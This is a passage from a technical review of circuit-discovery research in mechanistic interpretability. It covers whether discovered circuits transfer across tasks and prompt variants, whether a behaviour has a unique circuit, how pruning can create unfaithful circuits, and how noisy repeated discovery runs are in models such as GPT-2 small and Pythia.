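Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, so the two tasks seem to depend on different mechanisms. The circuit from the mixed prompts works on both tasks. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only this circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect that it combined two mechanisms.

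The same thing happened in all ten combinations of tasks and models that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG. It didn't always happen with the cruder EAP. The EAP circuit found from a mix of addition and entity binding prompts reached 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it mostly captured addition.

### Variants of the same task

Researchers rarely mix two tasks by accident, so it matters more whether a single task can contain several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing one aspect at a time, such as the number of people in the sentence, the order of the names, or whether the people had names or labels like "Person X". They found a circuit for each variant and ran it on the others. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the target variant's own circuit by more than the choice of test prompts could explain,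 and they used a bootstrap to estimate that margin.

Across three models, Rai and colleagues tested 136 pairs of variants. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. They regard the seven as their best evidence for separate mechanisms. Three of the seven, one in each model, paired indirect object sentences that used names with sentences that used letter labels. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.56 on the letter prompts, while the letter circuit reached 0.83. On the name prompts, the letter circuit reached 0.60 and the name circuit 0.73. Three others came from entity binding, with prompts that asked about objects at different positions in a list of eight.

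These counts may overstate how often mechanisms differ. The bootstrap accounts for variation in the test prompts but not between discovery runs, and some runs seem to have returned better circuits than others. When tested on prompts that mixed both name orders, the GPT-2 small circuit found on those prompts scored 0.73, while a circuit found on only one of the orders scored 0.85. A one-way failure may therefore mean only that one of the circuits is worse. The comparison also counts a higher score as better even when it exceeds the full network's score of 1. In one of the seven pairs, a circuit that scored 0.96 failed because the variant's own circuit scored 1.08, although 0.96 is closer to 1.

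Edge overlap poorly predicts which circuits transfer. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. Even two circuits from separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of only 0.58.

### Grouping prompts by their scores

Researchers usually don't know in advance which examples belong together. Data-driven Circuit Discovery, the method that Rai and colleagues propose, adds a grouping step before circuit discovery and leaves the rest of the workflow unchanged. Their version works as follows:

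1. Score every edge on each prompt separately with EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score. This gives a list of zeros and ones.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most.
4. Sort the prompts into K groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each prompt to the nearest of K group centres.
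5. Run ordinary circuit discovery on each group.

When they applied this method to a mixture of prompts from several tasks, every group in all three models contained prompts from only one task. For GPT-2 small, the mixture consisted of indirect object sentences and repeated lists of names that the model had to continue, and the method sorted these into seven groups. Circuits from the list groups had faithfulness near zero on almost all the indirect object sentences, as did circuits from the indirect object groups on almost all the lists. Circuits from random groups of the same sizes worked on both tasks, as expected from the mixing experiment.

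Within a single task, the results were weaker. The statistical rule for choosing K typically produced ten groups when there were only two or three variants, so Rai and colleagues set K to the number of variants by hand. The method then largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed in both directions. It put all the indirect object prompts and 87–99% of the entity binding prompts in groups dominated by one variant. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants, compared with two of the seven for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

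The method's benefit is this separation. It doesn't make the explanation smaller, because each group's circuit can have as many edges as the single circuit would have had. Rai and colleagues also don't use higher faithfulness as evidence for their groups, since picking the best of several circuits can raise the score even with random groups. They scored each test prompt with whichever circuit suited it best only to check that the circuits together covered all the prompts. They treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms and leave open how to decide which circuit applies to a new prompt.

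### Families of prompts

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method, ACC++, starts from the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards through the attention heads. For each head, it splits the incoming information into signals, each of which is one earlier component's output along one direction that the head reads. It removes the most influential signals until the head stops attending to the word in question, and the removed signals become edges of the circuit. The method needs only one pass through the network per prompt and no contrasting sentence. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the circuits have 154 edges on average.

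They then grouped the circuits by Jaccard overlap, counting two edges as the same only if they carried signals along the same direction. In GPT-2 small, the circuits form two families according to the order of the names. One covers sentences with the indirect object first, as in the Mary and John sentence, and the other covers sentences with it second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". In Pythia-160M, the families depend on the wording of the sentence, so an analyst can't predict the groups from the task alone.

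Both families in GPT-2 small use the same attention head in layer 9 to copy the name to the output, but the head receives different signals in each. When the indirect object comes second, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the copying head attends to that mark. When the indirect object comes first, the copying head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A diagram of heads and edges would not show this difference. Franco and colleagues used a language model to write and judge descriptions of the signals, so they call the interpretations suggestive. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals passed their statistical test for a reliable description.

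Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit from one family works on the other family's prompts. Rai and colleagues' figures allow a rough check with EAP-IG circuits. On sentences with the indirect object first, the circuit for the opposite order reached a faithfulness of 0.55, nearly as high as the 0.59 for those sentences' own circuit. On sentences in the opposite order, the indirect-object-first circuit reached 0.52, compared with 0.85 for those sentences' own circuit. The transfer works in only one direction, so it doesn't settle whether the two orders use different mechanisms.

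### The same heads on changed prompts

In an earlier study, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found more reuse. They changed the prompts so that the explanation given by Wang and colleagues should fail, for example by inserting "Mary was happy" before the part where John gives the drink. Both names then occur twice, so crossing out repeated names leaves no answer. GPT-2 small still prefers the right name about 89% of the time.

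Nainani and colleagues repeated the search with Wang and colleagues' method and found the same 26 nodes. The original circuit had 110 edges, and the new one had 10 more, which carry information about the second "Mary". The circuit for a version with three Marys had 20 more. The algorithm that researchers had described fails on these prompts, but the network handled them with almost the same circuit.

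They also found that a circuit can be almost perfectly accurate on new prompts and still be unfaithful to the full network. With two Marys in the prompt, the original circuit's logit difference was 2.72, compared with 2.12 for the full network. With three, it was 3.17, compared with 1.23. Ablating everything outside the circuit cut the routes that carry the information that "Mary" is repeated. The heads that detect repeated names therefore received only the information that "John" is repeated, and the circuit ruled out "John" almost every time. The circuit was so accurate because the ablation had removed the conflicting information that makes these prompts hard.

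### Different edges, same computation

Discovery methods can also return different circuits for different inputs even when the network does the same thing with all of them. Makou and colleagues showed this with the copying task from their repeated runs of ACDC. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the same five words again, then must produce the target. The contrasting prompt replaces the second set of five words with random ones.

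The rule is the same for all words, so Makou and colleagues could vary the words without changing the task. They sorted words into four bands by how often each occurs in the models' training text, and matched the bands for word length. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to frequency. They ran each of the five conditions three times in each of five Pythia models, using new words each time, and obtained 75 circuits.

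At first sight, the bands seem to use different circuits. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands in every model, and in the four largest models the circuits for rare words were bigger. Makou and colleagues then ran every circuit on test prompts from every condition:

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
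|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

On average, a circuit lost only one to three percentage points on other conditions. Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialization*, because the circuits look specialised but work almost equally well across conditions. But the averages hide a large asymmetry in the 1.4B model, where circuits for rarer words reached 92% on more common words, while circuits for more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger.

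Most of the full circuits' accuracy comes from edges that several conditions share. The edges found in all five conditions recover 71% of that accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions gives the shared core mentioned earlier, which recovers almost all of the remaining accuracy in every model above 70M parameters. The edges found in all five conditions include the standard copying mechanism, in which one head records which word came before each word, and a later head uses that record to find and copy the word that followed the current word last time.

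In another test, Makou and colleagues started from the edges common to all conditions and added those they classed as specific to one band. In the 1.4B model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and 73.3 points on the others, or 97% as much. In the smallest model, the gain on the other bands was 81% as large. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the added edges seem to include many that several conditions share, which would help on all of them. The gain equals the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit, yet the paper also reports that edges from only one condition contribute almost nothing.

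#### Swapping internal states

Makou and colleagues next ran a test that didn't depend on the discovered circuits. They took the residual stream at the last word of one prompt, inserted it into a run on another prompt, and checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. In the four largest models, it did at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands, and the rate was almost the same between bands as within one.

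These rates are for the layer where swapping worked best, which was near the end of the network in most models. By that point, the residual stream may already contain the finished answer. A successful swap therefore shows that the bands represent the answer in the same form, but it is weak evidence that the network computed it in the same way.

#### Could the tests detect two mechanisms?

A negative result means little if the method would have missed a real difference, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and under the other, it had to give the answer it had memorised for a query word, regardless of the rest of the prompt. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLP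 layers.

The same pipeline detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21 and an accuracy of 58% on the other rule. Adding the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The two rules relied on entirely different kinds of component, so this result shows that the tests can detect a large difference, but not that they would detect a subtle one.

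Makou and colleagues also repeated the main experiment on subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses "is" or "are" despite a nearby noun of the opposite number. They found another 75 circuits. Across the three bands they could match for word length, circuits did 0.2 to 1.9 points better on their own band, and the difference was statistically significant in only one model. Rare words didn't consistently produce larger circuits this time, and the transfer asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

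#### What the experiment could have missed

On the copying task, the transfer test could reliably detect an advantage only if it was at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Patching did show a small advantage. Makou and colleagues suspect that it is an artefact because it was not significant when they ablated with zeros or averages, but neither check is decisive. Ablating with zeros left the three largest models with almost no accuracy to compare. With averages, the added edges helped those models by 5 to 7 points more on their own band, which is a larger difference than under patching, though not significant.

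The circuits were also too coarse to show some kinds of specialisation. ACDC kept or removed each edge for all word positions together, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions and still appear to share it. The tests could not separate different features within one component either. A comparison of this kind could easily miss the difference that Franco and colleagues found, in which one head received different signals.

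### Testing edges or whole components

The results also depend on what researchers leave intact when they test a circuit. Suppose a head feeds 200 later components, and the circuit includes only one of those 200 edges. In edge-level evaluation, only that edge carries the original signal, and the other 199 carry the patched one. In source-level evaluation, the head keeps all 200 edges because at least one of them belongs to the circuit. The test therefore covers a much larger subgraph than the one the discovery method selected.

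Makou and colleagues measured the difference using the edges common to all five conditions. In the 1.4B model, these edges alone gave 12% accuracy. Keeping every outgoing edge of the same components intact raised accuracy by 85 points, to about 97%, so an incomplete circuit can appear almost perfect when tested this way. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points.

The 85 points are for this deliberately incomplete set of edges, not for a typical published circuit. The full circuits in the same model reached 88% at edge level, so source-level evaluation could have added at most 12 points. Source-level evaluation is most misleading when researchers compare small or partial circuits, because the additional edges can supply whatever each circuit lacks and make them all seem equally good.

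### Running every circuit on every group

Before calling two circuits two mechanisms, researchers should run every circuit on every group of inputs. The experiments above suggest how to make this a fair test:

1. Run discovery several times for each group, with fresh examples each time.
2. Test every circuit on new inputs from every group, keeping only the selected edges.
3. Compare each transferred circuit with several circuits from the target group, so that an unlucky discovery run doesn't look like a different mechanism.
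4. Compare the outputs with those of the full network as well as with the right answers, to catch circuits that succeed only because ablation removed a difficulty.

If circuits from one group do about as well on a second group as that group's own circuits, their different edges are not evidence of different mechanisms. If transfer works in only one direction, one circuit may contain the other's mechanism and more, or it may just be the better circuit. If transfer fails in both directions, by more than the variation between repeated runs, two mechanisms become much more likely. The seven pairs that Rai and colleagues found are the natural candidates, but their comparison used only one circuit per variant.

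Successful transfer is weaker evidence than failed transfer. The circuit that Rai and colleagues found on mixed prompts worked on both addition and entity binding because it contained both mechanisms, and a circuit found on a group that is itself a mixture could transfer for the same reason. Two groups can also use the same edges to carry different signals. Ruling that out requires a finer comparison, such as tracing the signals each head receives.

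## Whether a behaviour has one circuit to find

Even within one group of inputs, several circuits may pass the same tests. This is non-identifiability, in which incompatible explanations meet the same criteria and no amount of data would show which is correct. Instability is a different problem, in which the discovered circuit changes when the data, settings or method change. A result can be stable without being unique. In the earlier example, ACDC always tests A before B, so it never returns the equally good circuit that contains A. In contrast, an edge whose true score is just above the threshold will drop in and out of circuits found from small samples, but enough data would show that its score is above the threshold.

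The claim that a behaviour has "one circuit" can mean that only one set of components passes the tests, or that the network performs only one computation, which different sets may all capture. Finding several sets that pass contradicts the first claim but need not count against the second. For instance, the circuits from Makou and colleagues' repeated runs had different edges but did the same job.

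### Counting every explanation in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues trained networks on logic gates, including exclusive-or (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They kept the networks small enough to test every candidate explanation, and searched in two directions.

In one direction, they started from the network, listed every circuit with zero circuit error, and listed the ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates. For XOR, they found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 combinations. A circuit can have several interpretations because a neuron's activation level doesn't determine whether it stands for "true" or "false". For example, a neuron that is highly active only when both inputs are 1 computes AND if high activity stands for "true", and NAND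 if it stands for "false".

In the other direction, they started from an algorithm, such as "compute OR and NAND, then combine them with AND", and looked for parts of the network that could hold its intermediate values. To test a match, an analyst overwrites the neurons that supposedly hold the OR value with their activations on another input, and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. More than one algorithm passed this test perfectly. A mapping assigns the steps of an algorithm to parts of the network, and they also found 159 minimal mappings for XOR.

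The number of valid explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when the network was trained on more tasks at once, perhaps because more tasks leave fewer spare components. Another network, which recognised handwritten digits, was too large to search completely, but its last layers alone gave the 3,209 valid circuits mentioned earlier.

Such counts can exaggerate the disagreement. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that circuits can't be unique unless they are required to be minimal, because adding a part that doesn't affect the output produces another valid circuit. Five idle neurons turn one working circuit into 32. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, another study of small networks on logic tasks, found that simpler tasks left networks with a single causal pathway but more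 redundant circuits. Wider hidden layers also produced many more equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly linked to uniqueness.

Requiring a circuit to be minimal rules out unnecessary parts, but it doesn't guarantee a single answer. The exclusive-or network of Hadad and colleagues has two working circuits that share no components, and neither has an unnecessary part. Whether one circuit stands out can also depend on whether nodes or edges are compared. In a worked example, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* used counterfactual tests to look for the best set of nodes. Even when one set seemed to stand out, every variant of its edges scored the same.

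### Nearly disjoint subgraphs in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues looked for the same phenomenon in pretrained language models. They used DiscoGP, the mask-learning method that finds sheaves (subgraphs that work with everything else set to zero), and added a penalty for reusing edges. If R is the set of edges already found, the extra term is

λ_o · (1 / number of edges in the graph) · the sum over edges e in R of σ(l(e)),

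where σ(l(e)) is the probability that edge e stays. Edges in R therefore cost more than others, which pushes each new search away from earlier results.

On the indirect object task, this produced two sheaves that each chose the right name every time. One has 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, and they share 96, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the sheaves share about twice as many as expected by chance, even though the search penalised sharing. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the overlap as close to chance.

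The two sheaves are also much less distinct as sets of nodes. Each uses about 70% of the nodes, and their node overlap is 64%, compared with about 54% for random sets of those sizes. They mostly connect the same nodes in different ways.

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times, with and without the penalty:

| Indirect object task | Edges in all 20 sheaves | Edges in at least one | Average size | Average accuracy |
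|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starts only | 20 | 6,560 | 987 | 99.95% |
| With overlap penalty | 11 | 7,382 | 929 | 99.59% |

The searches return to the same part of the graph far more often than chance would predict, although the paper concludes that they don't converge on a common core. Twenty independent random sets of 987 edges would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and together they would cover about 15,000 edges. The penalised runs all have 11 edges in common, and those 11 reach over 90% accuracy by themselves.

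#### Three edges that do most of the work

From those 11 edges, Chen and colleagues extracted a sheaf of three, which chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. These edges form a single chain from the input to the MLP in layer 0, then to the value of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output.

Removing any one of the three edges from the full network leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so no single edge is indispensable. Removing any two reduces accuracy to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This drop is hard to explain because, once the edge from the head to the output is gone, the edge into the head can affect the answer only through other components in the last two layers, yet removing it as well lowers accuracy by another 68 points.

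Removing all three edges from the sheaves that Chen and colleagues had already found cut average accuracy to 52.3%. When they prohibited the three edges during the search, they found no sheaf with an accuracy above 80%. The search succeeded again when they split the task by the order of the names and looked for a separate sheaf for each order. They regard this as evidence that the three edges are not essential. But the failure on the original task, which mixes both orders, supports a shared core for that set of inputs, although an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no alternative exists.

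#### Other tasks, models and methods

The penalty also produced pairs of sheaves with low overlap (5.1% to 11.0%) and accuracies of 91.3% to 100% on eight other benchmarks, which covered grammar and completing Python documentation. In Pythia-160M, 20 runs again had few edges in common, but the sheaves were less accurate. They averaged about 80% on the indirect object task, so they are weaker evidence that several complete explanations exist.

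Other discovery methods also gave varied circuits. Chen and colleagues changed the order in which ACDC tests the attention heads within a layer, which have no natural order. With patching, the resulting circuits averaged 353 edges and 91% accuracy. They shared 174 edges, and 608 edges appeared in at least one circuit.

Edge Pruning shows how much the number of acceptable circuits depends on the criterion. When circuits only had to favour the right answer on the indirect object task, the lowest overlap between two runs was 0.06. When they had to match the full network's probabilities for every possible next token, it was 0.34. Chen and colleagues argue that requiring this match keeps edges unrelated to the task. But the requirement is closer to what faithfulness means, since a circuit can choose the right name and still reproduce the rest of the network's behaviour badly.

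### A theorem about nearly equal sums

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that large networks should contain different circuits with the same behaviour. Suppose four edges add 2.0, 1.9, 1.2 and 1.1 to the logit difference. The outer two add 3.1 together, and so do the inner two, so two circuits with no edge in common give the same output. Their proof extends this idea to many edges and prompts:

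1. Assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits on a given prompt, regardless of which other edges are present. A circuit's logits are then a constant plus the sum of its edges' contributions, apart from a small error.
2. List these sums for every prompt in a test set. If a circuit has s edges and no contribution is larger than B, each sum lies between −sB and sB.
3. Round each sum to the nearest multiple of δ. This leaves at most K = (2sB/δ + 1)^D different lists, where D is the number of sums in each list.
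4. If there are more than K circuits of size s, at least two must have the same rounded list, so their sums differ by at most δ. If there are enough more, two of the matching circuits must also have low overlap.
5. Suppose the full network's chosen answer leads every alternative by at least γ. Any circuit whose logits all lie within less than γ/2 of the network's then gives the same answers.

The last step is sound, because with a lead of 3.5, changing every logit by up to 1.7 still leaves the chosen answer ahead by at least 0.1. The earlier steps depend on stronger assumptions.

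Counting alone guarantees a match only for a limited number of prompts. The proof's simplified graph has one edge for each head and MLP. For GPT-2 small, that is 156 edges, which give at most about 6 × 10^45 circuits of any one size. Even if each prompt contributes only one number and B is no larger than δ, there are more possible lists than circuits after 20 prompts. For circuits of 1,200 edges in the full graph of 32,491, the limit is about 660 prompts. Adding prompts increases the number of possible lists but not the number of circuits, so the argument can't prove that several circuits would remain valid with unlimited data. They might, because the prompts in a task resemble each other.

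A match also shows only that two circuits agree, and two useless circuits can agree perfectly. To connect them to the full network, the proof assumes that any pruned circuit's logits stay close to the network's. Taken literally, this assumption makes every pruned circuit faithful, even one with hardly any edges, so the theorem assumes the faithfulness it is supposed to establish.

The assumption of fixed contributions is also doubtful. It is reasonable for small changes, but a sheaf removes about 97% of the edges, which changes what the remaining components receive. In the example with A, B and C, A's contribution depends entirely on whether B is present. The evidence for several working subgraphs in GPT-2 small therefore comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

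### Every subset of 12 neurons

Researchers can measure whether neurons' contributions add up in a small enough group. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected groups of 12 MLP neurons in pretrained models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The study followed a demonstration in which the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B and changed its answer to a *Lion King* riddle from "Scar" to "Simba".

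Yavuz asked three smaller models similar two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Answering requires the intermediate fact that the main character is Simba. Yavuz ran the model on the simpler question of who the main character is, then copied the 12 neurons' activations from that run into the run on the full question. An answer counted as flipped if the logit for "Simba" became higher than that for "Scar".

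| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where all 12 neurons flip the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flips it | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no shared neuron each work | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Variation explained by adding up single-neuron effects | 90% | 89% | 84% |

Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, although a subset typically had about 80% of the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted by more than the study's threshold. The groups selected for a question also worked when it was rephrased, and the ranking of subsets stayed almost the same. On different questions, these groups typically lowered the right answer's lead by only 9–18%, compared with more than 150% on their own question.

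The neurons' effects nearly add up, so different subsets may work because many neurons push in the same direction and the analyst can choose which ones to use, without two separate mechanisms being present. If effects added up exactly and all worked in the same direction, two separate subsets could both flip an answer only when the whole group had more than twice the necessary effect. That threshold is easier to reach when the right answer has a small lead. Separate subsets worked in 13 of 15 cases where it led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where it led by more. This pattern fits the explanation, but it is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results.

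The study also addressed a different question from Chen and colleagues', because a subset that can change an answer can't necessarily produce the behaviour without the rest of the network. The results cover only the 12 neurons Yavuz selected, mostly for their individual effects, so they provide little evidence about neurons that matter only in combination.

### Backup parts and parallel routes

Earlier work had found that networks can compensate for damage. In GPT-2 small, some heads, called backup heads, take over when an analyst ablates the main ones. According to Chen and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues described a related phenomenon in 2023, the hydra effect, in which another component takes over the function of an ablated head or layer.

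A backup component can create a second working circuit, but that circuit doesn't explain normal behaviour. Suppose component B is inactive whenever component A is active. A circuit that contains B but not A can pass a faithfulness test because ablating A activates B, but A produces the answer on ordinary runs. If A and B both send their signal on ordinary runs, they are parallel routes, and a description that mentions only one is incomplete.

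Chen and colleagues say their sheaves are of the latter kind, already active in normal operation. Their results on the complement, the network without a given sheaf, make this doubtful. Removing the 1,158 edges of one sheaf leaves 93% of the other sheaf's edges in place, along with most of the network. If the other sheaf were an independent route, the network should still choose the right name, but its accuracy is 46%, about the same as guessing.

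The 96 shared edges may be essential to both sheaves, which would make the two sheaves variations on a shared core. Or the other sheaf may work only when the rest of the network is inactive, because active components outside it would interfere. In either case, the network would not have two complete routes running side by side.

This conflict arises because DiscoGP's search objective rewards a sheaf when its complement, the rest of the network, can't do the task. If the network had parallel routes, removing one would leave a complement that could still do it. A search for independent routes would have to drop that reward and check that the network can still do the task after either route alone is removed.

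### Circuits that the search creates

A more basic objection to counting working subgraphs is that the search may create them. Optimising a mask involves many choices about which signals to remove, and with enough choices the search may produce a subgraph that works by a route the intact network never uses. Such a subgraph doesn't explain how the network gets its answer.

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou and colleagues (2019) took image classifiers with random weights and set some of those weights to zero, without training the rest. This was enough to reach 80% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 10% for guessing. They derived the mask, which determines which weights to zero, from a trained copy of the network, so it carried some information from training. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes another method by Zhou and colleagues, which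 learned a probability of keeping each weight and reached 65.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. These masks act on individual weights, which allow far more combinations than a language model's edges.

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found signs of the same problem in trained language models. Drori examined a pruning method from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025), which learns a yes-or-no mask over nodes by minimising the task error plus a penalty for each node it keeps. Gao and colleagues applied this method to transformers trained to have mostly zero weights, which tend to give small circuits that people can interpret.

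Drori first pruned a model on the task of choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. About 10 nodes were enough. Drori then replaced the targets with nonsense, using "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. Learning this rule would not have helped the model in training, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that serve other purposes.

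In another experiment, the task was to predict "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also give the right answer by predicting the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits with low error. When both people had the same gender, many of these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability, while the full model gave it 81% on average. Those circuits evidently used a rule that the model wasn't using.

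Drori also compared activations before and after pruning. One node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one. An attention head attended strongly to the name in the full model, but pruning removed everything that directs its attention, so it attended equally to every word. The pruned circuit still worked because it kept only parts of the head's value that respond to names.

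The three-edge sheaf of Chen and colleagues seems to have the same feature. Its only edge into the attention head goes to the value, so nothing reaches the query or key and the head must attend equally to all the words. Wang and colleagues found that this head normally attends to the correct name and suppresses it. With equal attention, "John", which occurs twice, gets twice the weight of "Mary", so the head should suppress "John" more. If so, the sheaf gets the right answer by reversing the head's usual effect. The edges are real and the sheaf works, but it doesn't describe what the head does in the full network.

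A commenter on Drori's post suggests a general cause. Removing many important nodes causes many errors, and an optimiser can choose which nodes to remove so that the errors cancel in a way that gives the required answer. The commenter recommends removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that the search can't rely on one combination.

The search can also find circuits in which a few nodes have the effect of many, because pruning weakens the signal in the residual stream and the rescaling before the output then amplifies it. When Drori fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. On prompts with two people of the same gender, fixing the rescaling made the circuits more accurate in the larger model but less accurate in the smaller one, so it doesn't solve the problem.

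Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, show that the evaluation itself can favour such circuits. They call the change in what the remaining components receive *context distortion*. They made pairs of equally large circuits by editing known ones, then compared a faithfulness score based on KL divergence with how often each circuit gave the full network's answer on new prompts. On the greater-than task, the worse circuit scored better in 4.4% of pairs when the removed components were patched and in 53.4% when they were set to zero. Restoring selected signals from the intact network reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors of this kind. The researchers also used patching to determine which circuit was better, which may explain part of patching's advantage. Even so, these results are a reason for caution about sheaves, which by definition have to work with zeros.

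### Which controls address the objection

Chen and colleagues report the complement's accuracy for every set of sheaves. This is a useful control because a route made entirely of edges that the network doesn't use would leave the complement working. In GPT-2 small, complements scored between 40% and 55% on average, so the sheaves contain edges that matter. But the control doesn't show that those edges have the same effect in the sheaf as in the full network. The three-edge sheaf also passes, even though it probably reverses the effect of its attention head.

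Another common control is a random circuit of the same size. Khadka used it as one of three tests to detect circuits that score well by exploiting the search's reward. If the random circuit fails, the choice of edges matters. But a random circuit isn't optimised, so its failure can't show how much of the selected circuit's success is due to the search. For example, Drori's nonsense circuit would almost certainly beat 30 random nodes too.

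Yavuz's work shows that a group of neurons can pass a random control and still be uninformative. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had no effect. The selected neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive and held on new questions, and in 8 of 10 cases two non-overlapping subsets each had at least half the full effect. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so setting them to zero had removed a constant that the model relies on, and there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

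Researchers could run the search on an untrained network of the same size, or on the trained network with nonsense targets, to measure what it can achieve by itself. The size of the resulting circuits would matter as much as their accuracy. In Drori's experiment, the nonsense rule needed three times as many nodes as the real one, so the real circuit probably reflected something the model had learned. Chen and colleagues report neither control for their sheaves, so it is unclear how many of the roughly 1,000 edges in a sheaf reflect what GPT-2 small learned, and how many the search added to make the subgraph work in isolation.

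## How much of the disagreement between runs is noise

Repeated searches of one network often return different edges. If the cause is too little data or rough estimates, better measurement should make the circuits more similar. But if an edge matters on some inputs and not on others, that difference will remain even with perfect measurement.

### Variation in the scores

Méloux and colleagues traced the disagreement through each step of discovery. They studied the indirect object, greater-than and subject–verb agreement tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

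They first measured each edge's effect exactly by patching it on one input at a time. This took so much compute that they did it for only two tasks in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. Exact patching involves no approximation, so this variation is real. The ratio doesn't show whether the inputs fall into groups, though. An edge with the same effect on 80% of inputs and none on the rest would give this ratio, but an edge whose effect varied smoothly could also give it.

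With EAP, the gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds errors that vary between inputs. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the signal is too weak to identify stable circuits reliably from a finite sample.

For most edges, averaging over inputs quickly reduces this noise. If the standard deviation of an edge's score across inputs is half the mean, an average over 100 inputs is typically off by about 5%. If the two are equal, the error is about 10%. Noise matters more for edges close to the threshold. Suppose an edge has a true mean score of 0.52, a standard deviation of 0.26 and a threshold of 0.50. About 22% of samples of 100 inputs would put it below the threshold, compared with fewer than 1% of samples of 1,000.

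Using more inputs doesn't correct an error that the approximation makes every time, such as the zero scores that EAP gives to the interchangeable edges from A and B in the earlier example.

### Variation in the circuits

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole discovery procedure with EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap datasets, on new datasets from the same generators, and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between pairs of circuits:

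| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
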